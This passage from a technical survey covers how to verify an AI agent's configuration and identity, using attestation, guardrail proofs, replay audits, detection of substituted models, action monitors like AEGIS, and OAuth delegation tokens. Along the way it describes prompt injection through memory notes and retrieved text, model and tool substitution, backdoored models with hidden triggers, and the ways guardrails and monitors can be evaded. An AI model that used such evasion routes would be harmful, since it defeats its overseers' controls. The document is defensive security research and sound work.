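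For tools, the manufacturer can get such observations from a gateway between the agent and the services it uses. Zhou built one that checks each call against the certificate. If purchasing-01 reported its old tool list and then tried to make a payment, the gateway could detect the call to an unlisted tool and refuse it. If the certificate showed the list itself and not only its hash, the payment service could also check the list and refuse to let an agent approved for searching and reading pay an invoice.

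A gateway can check only what passes through it, and an agent with its own internet connection might bypass it. The gateway also can't inspect the system prompt or the code that assembles the prompt. To confirm those, a supplier would need evidence from something the agent's software can't alter, such as the hardware of the machine the agent runs on.

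## Remote attestation of the agent's software and settings

Remote attestation uses a part of the machine that purchasing-01's program can't alter. That part hashes the agent's configuration, including its software, and signs the result so that a distant party can check it.

### Evidence and who checks it

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), an IETF document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines the roles that most later proposals use. The attester is the machine under examination. It produces evidence, a set of claims about its hardware, software and settings. A verifier examines the evidence and sends its findings to the relying party.

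If the payment service required attestation, the machine running purchasing-01 would be the attester and the payment service would be the relying party. The verifier might be a specialist company, since Intel, AMD, Arm and IBM each have their own evidence format and few payment services would want to interpret all four.

The verifier needs information from two other parties. The chip maker supplies an endorsement, such as a certificate showing that the signing key belongs to a genuine chip. Whoever is responsible for the software supplies reference values, which are the measurements an approved machine should produce. For purchasing-01, these might be the hashes of the releases the manufacturer has approved.

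Evidence can reach the verifier by two routes. Under the passport model, the attester sends its evidence to the verifier, gets back a signed result and shows it to any service that asks. Under the background-check model, the service receives the evidence and forwards it to the verifier. The passport model works even when the verifier is offline, but the result is older each time it is used. The background-check model gives a more up-to-date result, but it lets the verifier see which companies are dealing with each other.

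An attacker could also record good evidence and send it again after tampering with the machine. To prevent this, the payment service can send a nonce, an unpredictable number that the machine must include in what it signs. If the signed evidence contains the nonce, the machine signed it after receiving the nonce. Timestamps would be simpler, but many protected environments have no trustworthy clock. A third method uses a separate service that regularly sends the same marker to the machine and the payment service.

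### Measured start-up

A tampered program could give false information about itself, so each layer of software measures the next one before starting it. In an example from Birkholz and colleagues, code in read-only memory measures the bootloader, the small program that loads the operating system. The bootloader then measures the core of the operating system, which could measure an application such as purchasing-01. Nothing measures the first layer, so the verifier has to rely on the chip maker's endorsement of it. SPIRE, by comparison, usually accepts what the operating system reports about a program.

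Each measurement is a hash, and the machine adds it to a measurement register, a small store in a security chip or the processor. Software can't write a chosen value into this register. It can only extend the register:

new = H(old ‖ measurement)

The sign ‖ means the two values are joined end to end before hashing. The register starts at a known value, usually all zeros, and typically returns to it only when the machine restarts.

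A real hash is too long to work out by hand, so suppose H multiplies the old value by 31, adds the measurement, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 997. The measurements are 120 for the bootloader, 45 for the operating system and 300 for the agent's program.

| Step | Calculation | Register |
|---|---|---|
| Bootloader | 31 × 0 + 120 = 120 | 120 |
| Operating system | 31 × 120 + 45 = 3,765 | 774 |
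| Agent's program | 31 × 774 + 300 = 24,294 | 366 |

If someone alters the operating system so that its measurement becomes 46, the register's final value is 397. If the three measurements stay the same but the agent's program is measured before the operating system, the final value is 40. The final value therefore depends on both the measurements and their order.

An attacker could easily find a false measurement that brings the register back to 366 with this toy formula, but nobody knows a practical way to do the same with SHA-256.

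Like a single manifest hash, the final value doesn't show which component changed, so the machine also sends a log of the individual measurements. The verifier recalculates the final value from the log and checks that it matches the signed one. If an attacker has removed or altered an entry, the check will fail.

### Protecting and measuring a running program

Measured start-up can't protect a program once it is running. A trusted execution environment can, by isolating the program's code and data from the rest of the machine, including the operating system and the cloud company's software. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) compares six such technologies. Intel's SGX protects selected parts of an application. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine. This suits an agent better because the operator doesn't have to split up its program, but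 it leaves more software to trust. Nvidia's H100 extends the protection to the graphics processor, which usually holds a model's weights while the model runs.

The technology is widely available. Forough and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of more than 600 IT leaders in which 18% said their organisations used it in production and 57% were testing it. These figures cover all kinds of software. In their own survey, the researchers found no established framework that protects an agent from end to end.

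Some of these environments have registers that software can extend while it runs. Intel's TDX has four. Purchasing-01's harness could extend one with the hash of the payment tool's definition at 09:21 and with the hash of the new prompt at 09:30. If the agent removed the payment tool at 09:27, the register would still reflect the tool's addition, because later extensions can't undo earlier ones. A verifier could use this to enforce Zhou's stricter rule, under which an agent stays locked out once its tools have differed from its certificate.

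But the register contains only what the harness puts into it. The harness therefore has to be part of the measured software, and it has to detect each change and record it before it takes effect. If the provider replaced the model at 09:38 without changing its name, the harness would have nothing to record. The restart at 09:52 causes a different problem, because the new machine's registers start from zero. The harness could extend one of them with a hash of the log from which it resumes, but the verifier would need the first machine's last evidence to check that log.

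### Which parts of an agent a machine can measure

An agent's model, tools and prompt can change while its program file stays the same, as Mihalcea, Sardar and colleagues (2026) also note in *Use Cases and Properties for Integrating Remote Attestation with Secure Channel Protocols*. Some parts of an agent are much easier to measure than others.

| Part | What the machine can measure | What remains unknown |
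|---|---|---|
| Agent's program | The code | Code the agent writes or downloads later |
| Model run by the operator | The weights | How the model will behave |
| Model run by a provider | The name the agent requests | Which weights produced the reply |
| System prompt | The text | Whether an edit matters |
| Tools | The definitions, and any code on the same machine | Code on a supplier's server |
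| Memory | The notes at one moment | Whether the notes are true or safe |

Memory is hard to approve, even though it is easy to hash. Nobody could have prepared a reference value for the 09:06 note, because its text didn't exist until the agent wrote it. A verifier could at most confirm that approved software had written the note, which wouldn't show that the note was true.

Tools on other machines would need their own evidence. The invoice tool's supplier could run its server in a trusted execution environment and publish reference values for its code. The payment service would then have to check two machines, and more if the supplier's server relied on others. Forough and colleagues list this kind of combined attestation as an open problem in the field.

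Purchasing-01 uses a model through a commercial service, so the manufacturer's machine never holds the weights. The machine can show that its program contacted the provider's genuine address, but the provider would have to vouch for everything after that.

### When too many configurations are valid

In the simplest use of reference values, the verifier accepts a machine if its final register value is on an allow-list. This works for a router whose maker releases a few versions a year, but it works badly for an agent.

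Suppose the manufacturer accepts three model versions, four prompts, and two versions of each of ten tools. That makes 3 × 4 × 2¹⁰ = 12,288 valid configurations. If the harness adds the tools to the register in whatever order they load, each configuration can produce 10! = 3,628,800 different final values. The total is about 45 billion, and accepting a fifth prompt would add about 11 billion more.

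The manufacturer can remove the effect of order by sorting the tools first, as in a manifest. The verifier can also check each log entry separately, which requires only 3 + 4 + 20 = 27 approved hashes. The architecture of Birkholz and colleagues allows for this, since a verifier can compare a claim with one value, a set of values or a range, or check it against another claim.

A verifier that checks entries one at a time can accept combinations that nobody has tested. An old prompt with no spending limit might be harmless while purchasing-01 can only search, but not once it has a payment tool. The manufacturer could write a rule that accepts the payment tool only with a prompt that contains the limit. But someone has to think of each such rule in advance, and the verifier still can't list acceptable memories.

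### The gap between measurement and action

Suppose purchasing-01's machine measures the agent at 09:00 and stores the result. At 09:55 the payment service sends a nonce, and the machine signs it together with the stored measurement. The signature is seconds old, but it covers a 55-minute-old measurement that predates all seven changes. Birkholz and colleagues make the signer responsible for ensuring that the values it signs are still current.

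Measuring again at 09:55 shrinks the gap, but the agent could still pass the check and then load a different tool before it sends the payment. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. Mihalcea (2026), in *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation*, writes that frequent checks reduce the exposure but can't eliminate it. Ideally, a relying party could confirm that every change to a machine follows a policy it accepts, but Mihalcea knows of no current system that guarantees this.

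Tying the evidence to the action is a partial remedy. A measured program could prepare the payment, hash the amount and the recipient, and include this hash in the signed evidence. The payment service would then know which program had prepared that exact payment, and nobody could change the details afterwards. However, the service still could not tell from the evidence that a false note from 09:06 had led the agent to choose the recipient.

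### Proof-of-Guardrail

In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) tie evidence to an agent's responses in this way, but they measure a wrapper program around the agent rather than the agent itself. The wrapper's code is public and includes a guardrail, which is a safety check on the agent's inputs and outputs. The agent's prompts and other details stay private.

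The wrapper starts inside a trusted execution environment, which measures it. The developer then loads the agent into the wrapper. When a user sends a message, the wrapper applies the guardrail and obtains signed evidence containing its measurement and a hash of the message and the response. The user computes the expected measurement from the public code and compares it with the one in the evidence. A match shows that the declared guardrail ran before the response went out.

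Jin and colleagues tested this on OpenClaw, an open-source agent, using OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. They changed a line of the guardrail's code in ten trials, a byte of the evidence in 100, and the response in another 100. The user's check detected every change.

The protected version took 25% to 38% longer than an ordinary one, depending on the task. In one set of tests, the average time to generate a response rose from about 2.1 to 2.8 seconds. Producing the evidence took another 0.1 seconds, and checking it took 5 milliseconds. The rented machine cost $0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104, about 18 times as much but still little for an agent that handles large invoices. The price is higher mainly because the protected environment needs more memory.

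For purchasing-01, the wrapper could enforce a rule that payments go only to accounts in the manufacturer's records. The agent could change its memory, prompt, tools and model inside the wrapper without changing the measurement. The payment service wouldn't need to assess those changes, as long as every payment had to pass through the wrapper. This avoids the problem of too many valid configurations, because only the part that the payment service relies on has to stay the same.

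The measurement doesn't identify purchasing-01, though, since any company could put its own agent in the same public wrapper. The payment service would still need the agent's ordinary credential to determine whose money the agent was spending.

Guardrails also make mistakes. In the tests, Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, caught only 54% of the unsafe examples. A dishonest developer can study the public code and design an agent that gets around the guardrail. An agent that can run commands inside the protected environment might bypass the wrapper, so Jin and colleagues suggest letting developers load only prompts, not executable code. They also warn against advertising the evidence as proof of safety. A simple rule about bank accounts should be harder to evade than a model that classifies text, but it covers much less.

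### Agent Trust Infrastructure

The simulation in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* instead checks the agent's own configuration. Its monitor refuses a request if the model, the hash of the system prompt or one designated tool differs from the approved version. The monitor does not check any other tools.

The simulation contained eight organisations, and the attacks took place within or between two of them. Each attack had five wordings, and each wording ran three times on each of five models, for up to 75 trials per attack. Other language models judged whether the system had stopped the attack.

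| Attack | Stopped without the configuration check | Stopped with it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone substitutes another model | 0% | 100% |
| Someone replaces the tool | 81% | 100% |
| Someone alters the system prompt | 27% | 100% |
| Retrieved text contains hidden instructions | 52% | 52% |

The first row is the most informative. The substitute was GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model, and it did the job it was given, so no other defence in the simulation detected the swap. In the next two rows, models sometimes recognised that a request was harmful and refused it. The check made no difference to attacks that hid instructions in retrieved text, which resemble the risk from purchasing-01's 09:06 note.

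The three perfect scores follow almost directly from the design, since each attack changed exactly what the monitor compared. The monitor identified the tool by its module and function names, so an attacker who changed the code but kept both names would presumably have passed the check.

Unsigned checks inside one process aren't remote attestation. The monitor also ran them only when a request first arrived, not for agents that the request reached later. If purchasing-01 passed the check and then asked another company's agent for a quotation, the second agent could be using a substituted model without anyone noticing.

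The paper's accompanying software package comes closer to real attestation. It lets each request carry a signed report of the agent's current model, tools and prompt, which the receiving company compares with the approved versions in the agent's identity token. But the package uses no special hardware, and the report comes from the machine that hosts the agent, so a compromised machine could falsify it. The results in the table come from the simulation.

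### Repeated checks during a connection

Purchasing-01 might keep one encrypted connection to the payment service open all morning, so the service needs a way to request new evidence without closing the connection.

In *Dynamic Attestation for AI Agent Communication*, Jiang and Wang (2025) propose that before an agent takes an action with serious consequences, the other party must be able to obtain fresh evidence covering both the machine and the agent's current state, which may include its model, tools and policies. Their draft was due to expire in May 2026, but Mihalcea's later document includes a very similar requirement and gives starting a payment as an example.

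Both drafts also require the evidence to be tied to the connection. Otherwise, an attacker running a tampered copy of purchasing-01 could request evidence from the genuine agent's machine and pass it on as its own. The evidence would be fresh and correctly signed but would describe the wrong machine. Mihalcea cites a serious 2026 vulnerability as an example of what can happen without this tie.

None of this is a standard yet. Mihalcea's document belongs to SEAT, an IETF working group on combining attestation with encrypted connections, and it describes requirements without specifying a protocol. According to the IETF's *SEAT Working Group meeting* minutes from March 2026, the chairs wanted to adopt the requirements first, then compare the proposed solutions. The IETF's *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)* page shows that the requirements were still the group's only adopted document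 by late October, and it lists seven related proposals that were still individual drafts.

An application might start using a connection before the attestation has succeeded. Paul Wouters raised this problem at a November 2025 meeting, according to the IETF's *SEAT* minutes, and said he couldn't see how formal analysis would cover it. A payment service with this flaw could pay purchasing-01's invoice before receiving the failed attestation result.

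Other drafts deal with what the evidence should contain. The IETF already has a general format, the Entity Attestation Token. *Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents* (Messous, Morand and Liu, 2026) adds fields for agents, including a hash of the model's weights and a list of the online services an agent may call. For a model behind a commercial service, the token would contain only a model identifier, which the verifier could compare with a statement from the provider. The draft leaves prompts and tools for future work, so the token could show purchasing-01's permission to call the payment service but would have no field for the prompt edit at 09:30.

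This is also an individual draft, and the February version was due to expire on 27 August 2026. A separate proposal for describing an agent's abilities, the IETF's *Capability Attestation Extensions for the Entity Attestation Token (EAT)*, is no longer active. A more recent proposal on audit records, *Composing Application-Layer Action Evidence with Remote Attestation Procedures* (Sokolov, 2026), would tie signed records of an agent's actions to evidence from its machine.

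### Attacks on the hardware

All these designs depend on the key that signs the evidence staying secret. An attacker who extracts it can sign measurements of software that never ran, and a verifier that trusts the key will accept them.

Some attacks use only software, for example to exploit a flaw in the processor or infer secrets from small differences in timing. Chip makers usually respond with updates and advice for programmers. Attestation evidence can include the version of the chip's internal software, so a verifier can refuse machines that haven't installed an update.

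Physical attacks are harder to fix. Birkholz and colleagues mention opening the chip, disturbing its power supply and measuring its power use. In 2025 several academic teams placed inexpensive devices between a server's processor and its memory, and some teams recovered keys used for attestation. Intel and AMD replied that their products aren't designed to withstand attackers with this kind of physical access.

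Their position is easier to accept when a large cloud company guards the machine and has no reason to attack its own customers. In the Proof-of-Guardrail tests, for example, Jin and colleagues openly rely on Amazon to measure the code correctly and protect the keys. The position is harder to accept if the manufacturer runs purchasing-01 on a server in its own office, because the manufacturer then has physical access to the machine whose evidence the payment service is supposed to trust.

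A verifier can reduce this risk by accepting only particular machines, such as those in a known data centre, instead of any machine with a genuine chip from one maker. But when purchasing-01 restarts on another machine at 09:52, it will fail the check unless the verifier accepts that machine too.

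## Checking the model and its behaviour from outside

Remote attestation needs suitable hardware, and it covers a commercial model only if the provider takes part. Without attestation, a payment service that deals with purchasing-01 can judge the agent only by its behaviour. The service, or an auditor working for it, can replay recorded requests, test which model is answering, or monitor whether the agent's actions fit its job.

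### Replaying recorded requests

Zhou, who designed the capability-bound certificates, also proposes a replay check. An auditor takes a request from the agent's log, sends it to the model named in the certificate with the same settings, and compares the new answer with the recorded one. The main measure, CharMatch, is the share of positions where the two answers have the same character. The agent passes if this share reaches a set threshold. The original sender also signs a hash of the request, so purchasing-01 can't later invent a request that would explain its answer.

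Suppose an impostor's answers fail this comparison on a fraction ε of calls. The impostor passes one randomly chosen check with probability 1 − ε, and *n* independent checks with probability (1 − ε)^*n*. If ε were large, a perfect record would be very unlikely. An auditor who accepts a risk α of being fooled can therefore conclude from *n* passes that

ε ≤ 1 − α^(1/*n*).

With α = 0.05, the limit is about 3% after 100 checks and 0.3% after 1,000. Zhou's table uses a stricter α of 0.01, which gives a limit of 4.5% after 100 checks.

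The checks have to be independent and resemble the agent's real work. The auditor must pick calls at random from everything the agent does, and the impostor must not be able to predict which ones. A hundred nearly identical price queries would provide little more evidence than one. Picking from past calls is safer than sending test requests, because the agent has already answered by the time the auditor chooses, but this works only if the log is complete.

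Checks can still miss rare misconduct. An impostor that misbehaves on one call in 1,000 has a 90% chance of passing 100 checks and a 37% chance of passing 1,000. If purchasing-01 makes 10,000 calls a month, a 0.3% limit on bad calls still allows 30 of them, and a thief might need only one, such as the call for the month's largest invoice.

CharMatch can also miss a small but important change. If an impostor changed all 22 characters of a bank account number in a 1,000-character payment instruction, the text would still match at 97.8%, above the 85% threshold used in one of Zhou's live tests.

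### How repeatable the models are

Replay is useful only if the genuine model gives much the same answer twice. Zhou tested this in 5,400 calls to nine models, all now fairly old, from seven providers. The prompts covered six types of task, and Zhou set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero.

| Model | Average match with its own earlier answers |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.987 |
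| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.823 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.701 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.617 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.528 |
| Grok 4 | 0.402 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.392 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.225 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.169 |

The most repeatable model scored 5.8 times as high as the least repeatable. Answers from different models had an average match score of 0.114, only slightly below the score for Kimi K2.5's answers compared with each other. Part of the spread comes from the measure, because one extra word near the start of an answer shifts every later character, and two almost identical texts can then score close to zero.

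A single comparison is therefore weak evidence. At 0.146, the best threshold Zhou found for CharMatch, the rates of false alarms and missed substitutions add up to about 43%. These errors also weaken the limit on ε, which requires the agent to pass every check. An honest agent that passed each check 90% of the time would pass 100 in a row about three times in 100,000. For most of these models, the auditor would have to tolerate some failures, which could let an impostor go undetected.

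Replay was better at detecting deliberately altered models. Zhou retrained three small open models to misbehave when a prompt contained a hidden trigger. Ten checks detected 99.1% of the altered models on average, and at least 90% in each of the 357 test set-ups. The retraining had also changed the models' ordinary answers, which made the altered models easy to detect. Zhou expects that subtler alterations could be harder to detect.

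The auditor also needs access to the same model version and has to read the agent's prompts and answers, which may contain business secrets. Zhou instead proposes a cryptographic proof that two texts match well enough, which reveals neither text. For texts of about 1,000 characters, the proof takes 174 milliseconds to create and 1.3 milliseconds to check. But it doesn't show that the second text came from the declared model, so the auditor has to trust whoever ran the replay.

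### Detecting a substituted model

Many companies buy access to models through resellers, which can save money by passing some requests to a cheaper model. If the manufacturer uses a reseller, the model behind purchasing-01 could change while the name stays the same.

*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a reseller is serving the model it advertises by using questions at the edge of that model's knowledge. An auditor might ask for the length of a little-known river. A model may give the same wrong figure every time, while other models give different ones. The auditor collects the official service's answers to several hundred such questions and keeps only the questions whose answers stay the same when the prompt or temperature changes. The auditor then puts these questions to the reseller and counts the mismatches. Claude Opus 4.6's answers, for example, differed from its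 own stored answers on 4.3% of questions. One reseller's version also differed on 4.3%, and another's on 47.9%.

Across 16 commercial models, the test caught all 155 substitutions by a model in the same price class or a cheaper one. It raised no false alarms in 16 checks of genuine models, but with so few checks, the formula used for replay still allows a false-alarm rate of up to 17%. A later round with newer models added 28 checks without a false alarm. The most expensive audit, of GPT-6 Astra, cost about $0.67.

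Partial substitution is harder to detect. In simulations, two rounds of questions caught 95% of cases once the reseller diverted 15% to 34% of requests to a budget model, or 22% to 55% to a model of similar class. A reseller that recognised the questions could forward them to the genuine model, so the auditor has to keep writing new ones.

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) focuses on partial substitution. Its test sends ordinary requests and measures how surprising each reply would be if the claimed model had written it. An honest provider's settings tend to shift these measurements together across all replies, so the test adjusts for a common shift before counting the replies that are still unusually surprising. The auditor needs a copy of the claimed model to compute this, so the test only works for models with downloadable weights.

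The false alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of the 26 ordinary honest services. When another model answered one request in ten, an audit of 200 requests detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. Detection was worst when the previous release of the claimed model replaced it, Qwen3.6-27B in place of Qwen3.8-27B. When the developer's own platform served the older release and the replies were long, the test detected it at most 7% of the time, even when it answered a quarter of requests. A move between neighbouring versions, like purchasing-01's at 09:38, may be just as hard to detect.

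A test can also flag a model that hasn't changed. Mei and colleagues found one service that openly adds its own system prompt to every request, and their test flagged it in 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with long ones. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports that another method, IRIS, flagged a completely different model in 78% of audits and a small temperature change in 8%. But IRIS also flagged the same model in 60% of audits when the temperature was set to zero.

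Such errors matter when someone accuses a company. Fang and colleagues tested five models with various role prompts, temperatures and retrieved documents. An older test called MET, which compares the overall distribution of replies, raised a false alarm in 29 of 30 cases where the model was the one claimed, while KBF raised none. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied MET to unofficial resellers, and in one comparison two of three services offering GPT-4o-mini failed. Those two may have used a different model, or just a different prompt. Fang and colleagues flagged 7 of 28 reseller services with their own test, but they call this only an inconsistency that needs further evidence.

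These tests suit the manufacturer, which pays for the model and can ask it anything. They are harder for the payment service to use, because it receives only payment requests from purchasing-01, and an agent with a narrow job might refuse to answer questions about rivers.

### Measuring the agent itself

A model test covers only one part of an agent. Perrier and Bennett (2025) argue in *Position* that measuring the whole agent from its outputs is harder, partly because small changes in wording can alter a model's answers. Someone who sends two requests to "the same agent" can't tell from the text of the replies alone whether the same agent answered both.

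In *Agent Identity Evals*, Perrier and Bennett (2025) propose five measures, each running from 0 to 1. They tested the measures in five experiments in which GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old OpenAI model, played agents with a written name, role and goals.

| Measure | What it covers | Experiments that scored 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiability | How often fresh copies give the expected name and role | 0 of 5 |
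| Continuity | How often the agent correctly recalls earlier parts of a session | 3 of 5 |
| Consistency | How often its answers agree when someone rewords a question | 4 of 5 |
| Persistence | How similar its account of itself stays from session to session | 3 of 5 |
| Recovery | How far corrections bring it back after a misleading prompt | 1 of 5 |

All the other scores were 0. Recovery, for example, compares distances between descriptions. If a misleading prompt moves the agent 0.4 away from its original description and three corrections reduce that distance to 0.1, the recovery score would be 1 − 0.1/0.4 = 0.75.

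Perrier and Bennett note that they used a strict matching rule when they got zeros for identifiability, and that a looser one could give a different result. The persistence formula is also fragile. It divides the change between neighbouring sessions by the largest change between any two sessions. With only two sessions these are the same number, so even a slight difference in wording gives a score close to 0.

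The scores didn't reliably predict how well an agent worked either. After each set of identity tests, the agent had to plan a task while another model inserted irrelevant text. In one experiment, the agent's persistence score was perfect with or without a memory that retrieved earlier notes, but it planned better without the memory. In another, it planned well despite a recovery score of 0. An agent that can't state its own name may therefore still buy the right cardboard, which presumably matters more to the manufacturer.

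### Remembering each part of a role but never all of it

An agent can also pass a memory test and still ignore its instructions. Perrier and Bennett (2026) explain how in *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents*. The paper is about machine consciousness, but its argument also applies to a purchasing agent.

Suppose purchasing-01 has two rules in its memory: buy only packaging, and never pay a new bank account without asking. The harness retrieves the notes that most resemble the current request. When an auditor asks about bank accounts, the harness retrieves the second rule and the agent recites it correctly. When an invoice for cardboard arrives, the harness retrieves the first rule and some notes on cardboard, so the second rule is not in the model's context when it decides whether to pay.

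Let ◇*p* mean that *p* holds at some step during a period. Then ◇(*p* ∧ *q*) implies ◇*p* ∧ ◇*q*, but the reverse doesn't follow, because two rules can each be present at some step without both being present at the same step.

Perrier and Bennett turn this into two scores. Weak persistence is the share of periods in which every part of the role appears at some step, and strong persistence is the share in which all the parts appear at the same step. If a role consists of two rules, one present only at even steps and the other only at odd steps, weak persistence is 1 and strong persistence is 0.

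The paper proves that such an agent is possible but reports no experiments, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. An outsider can't calculate the strong score because it requires a record of what the harness gave the model at every step. Even a perfect score would show only that the rules were in the model's input, not that the model followed them. The manufacturer could avoid this failure by putting both rules in the system prompt, which the harness sends with every call.

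### Whether actions fit the job

An agent's actions are easier to check than its account of itself. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes AEGIS, a system for AI agents on shared supercomputers. It is meant for cases where an attacker has taken over an agent that has valid credentials, for example by hiding instructions in a data file.

In AEGIS, each computing job has a signed profile that lists the folders, network addresses and tools the agent may use and limits the running time and amount of data. A person can write the profile or start from a template, or a language model can derive it from the task. A monitor in the operating system records when the agent opens a file, starts a program or makes a network connection. Every second, the monitor sends signed evidence to a central verifier, which compares it with the profile. Depending on how serious a violation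 is, AEGIS can slow the job, withdraw access to files, suspend the job or end it.

Li and colleagues staged four kinds of attack. In three of them, the instructions came from a shared data file, a temporary folder shared with another user's job, or a compromised tool. In the fourth, two hijacked agents worked together to move data out. AEGIS detected each attack in all three trials. Detection took about half a second, by which time 50 to 519 bytes had typically left the machine. The verifier used less than 0.055% of the processor's time. None of the four simpler defences caught more than two of the attacks.

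AEGIS needs several kinds of rule to do this. In a controlled version of the test, removing any one of four specialised checks let one attack through, and a version that checked only file paths caught none. The full AEGIS system raised no alerts during 42 legitimate actions in six ordinary jobs, but that is a small sample for a system that would monitor agents all day. The researchers designed both the attacks and the profiles, and a real attacker could look for a harmful action that the profiles don't forbid.

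If the manufacturer ran a similar monitor, purchasing-01's profile at 09:00 would allow searching for suppliers and reading invoices. The monitor would raise an alert when the agent first contacted the payment service after 09:21. AEGIS reacts after the event, though, so one payment might already have gone through. Once somebody had added the payment service to the profile, a transfer to a thief's account would look like any other, because the monitor can read the address and the amount of data but not the encrypted content. The payment service would have to check the account.

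### Identity or only change

The results of Fang and colleagues show that an auditor can identify a model quite well from its behaviour, at least when the auditor has a reference to compare it with. The same tests can't identify an agent, because thousands of agents use the same model and would give the same wrong length for the same river. Nor can an auditor use them to distinguish the two copies of purchasing-01 that may be running after 09:52.

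A behavioural test can also raise a false alarm. The operator's prompt edit at 09:30 could change how purchasing-01 writes and negotiates, which would trigger the test even though the edit was deliberate and the manufacturer still regards purchasing-01 as the same agent.

The methods are better at revealing change, but each covers only part of the configuration. Replay could detect the new model at 09:38. It would probably miss the 09:06 note, because the note is part of the recorded input and the genuine model would respond to it the same way. A monitor like AEGIS wouldn't flag the new model if the agent kept to its job.

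A failed test is therefore a good reason to hold a payment and ask the manufacturer what has changed, but passing is weaker evidence and can't replace the agent's credential.

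## Sub-agents and the passing on of authority

At 09:45, purchasing-01 starts a sub-agent to compare prices. Suppose the sub-agent has to log in to a seller's website, because the seller shows its trade prices only to registered customers. The site also takes orders. The manufacturer could give the sub-agent access in three ways.

| What the sub-agent gets | What the seller's site learns | What the sub-agent can do there |
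|---|---|---|
| Its parent's credential | The request comes from purchasing-01 | Everything purchasing-01 can do, including placing orders |
| Its own identifier and certificate | The request comes from a program named price-checker | Whatever the site allows price-checker to do |
| Only a narrower permission | Whoever holds the permission may read prices until 10:30 | Read prices |

Sharing the parent's credential takes no extra work, but then the seller can't treat the two agents differently. If the sub-agent overloads the site with requests, the seller has to block purchasing-01 as well.

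A separate identifier solves this, although the seller can't tell from the name "price-checker" which company the program works for. The identifier also lets the seller track what each sub-agent looks at, which could reveal what the manufacturer plans to buy.

A narrow permission reveals the least, but a thief who copied it could use it unless it works only with a particular private key.

The manufacturer can also combine these in a token that contains the sub-agent's identifier, the company it works for and a narrow permission. OAuth has a standard way to obtain such a token.

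### Token exchange

Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, an IETF standard also known as RFC 8693, describe how a program can trade one token for another. In this case, the harness would send two tokens to the manufacturer's token server. The subject token shows on whose behalf the request is made, and the actor token shows who will act. The harness also states which site the new token is for and what it should permit. The server checks both tokens and issues a new one, shown here without its times and signature:

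```
{
  "iss": "https://tokens.manufacturer.example",
  "aud": "https://seller.example",
  "sub": "manufacturer",
  "scope": "read_prices",
  "act": {
    "sub": "price-checker",
    "act": {
      "sub": "purchasing-01"
    }
  }
}
```

The `iss` field identifies the server that issued the token, `aud` the site that should accept it, and the first `sub` the subject, here the manufacturer. The outer `act` field identifies the current actor, price-checker, and the `act` nested inside it identifies the earlier actor, purchasing-01. In a longer chain, the oldest actor would be the most deeply nested.

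If the harness leaves out the actor token, the new token identifies only the subject, and the seller can't tell that it is dealing with an agent. Jones and colleagues call this impersonation, and call it delegation when the actor keeps a separate identity. Even if the harness sends both tokens, the server may issue a new token that doesn't identify both parties.

The seller can read purchasing-01's name in the token above but may not use it to decide on access. The standard requires the seller to consider only the top-level fields and the current actor, and describes earlier actors as "informational only". If the seller had blocked purchasing-01 after a series of false orders, price-checker's token would still pass, because it lists purchasing-01 only as an earlier actor.

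A seller can't assume that the list of earlier actors is complete, because the OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange standard has no common rules for preserving or validating the chain from one exchange to the next (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026). Their draft, *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, proposes six ways to handle the chain, which differ in how much of it the seller sees and whether the seller can verify it. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) addresses the related problem that different types of token have no consistent way to show who is acting for whom or what kind of actor is involved.

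The manufacturer can decide in advance who may act for it. A token can contain a `may_act` field that identifies a permitted actor, and the server can check this field before it issues a new token. The field contains only information about identity, so price-checker would still match it after switching to another model.

An exchange also happens only once and doesn't closely link the old token to the new one. If the operator reduced purchasing-01's permissions at 09:50, price-checker could keep the permission it received at 09:45 until its token expired, unless the company had built a way to pass on the change.

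### Transaction tokens

A payment service may consist of many programs. If they pass purchasing-01's access token to one another, an attacker might find it in a log file and use it to start another payment or increase the amount. Kasselman and colleagues recommend using transaction tokens inside the service instead.

*Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) describes how transaction tokens work. When purchasing-01 asks to pay an invoice, the payment service's entry point exchanges the agent's access token for a transaction token, and the internal programs receive only the new token. It contains a unique number, the party behind the request, the purpose, and details such as the amount. The issuer signs the contents so that other programs can detect changes. In the draft's example, the token covers a purchase of 100 Microsoft shares and expires after six minutes.

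The issuer must not allow more than the original token did, and it must refuse the request if it can't determine what the original allowed. Programs outside the trust domain must not accept the token. The payment service could therefore use transaction tokens internally, but purchasing-01 couldn't use one on the seller's website.

A thief could still reuse a stolen transaction token before it expired. A program can prevent this by recording each token's number when it accepts the token. Tulshibagwale and colleagues note that this may not be feasible when several copies of a program share no record. Each copy could then accept the same token once.

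By August 2026 the OAuth working group had reached consensus on the draft, but it was not yet a finished standard.

*Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026), an individual draft from October, adapts the design to chains of agents. Each agent is supposed to request a replacement token before it passes the work on. In Raut's example, an assistant from outside a company makes a request on a user's behalf, and the company's billing agent continues it.

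| Field | First token | Billing agent's token |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The user | The user |
| `act` | Outside assistant | Outside assistant |
| First agent | Outside assistant | Outside assistant |
| Latest agent | Outside assistant | Billing agent |
| Number of agents | 1 | 2 |
| Permission | Process billing | The same or narrower |

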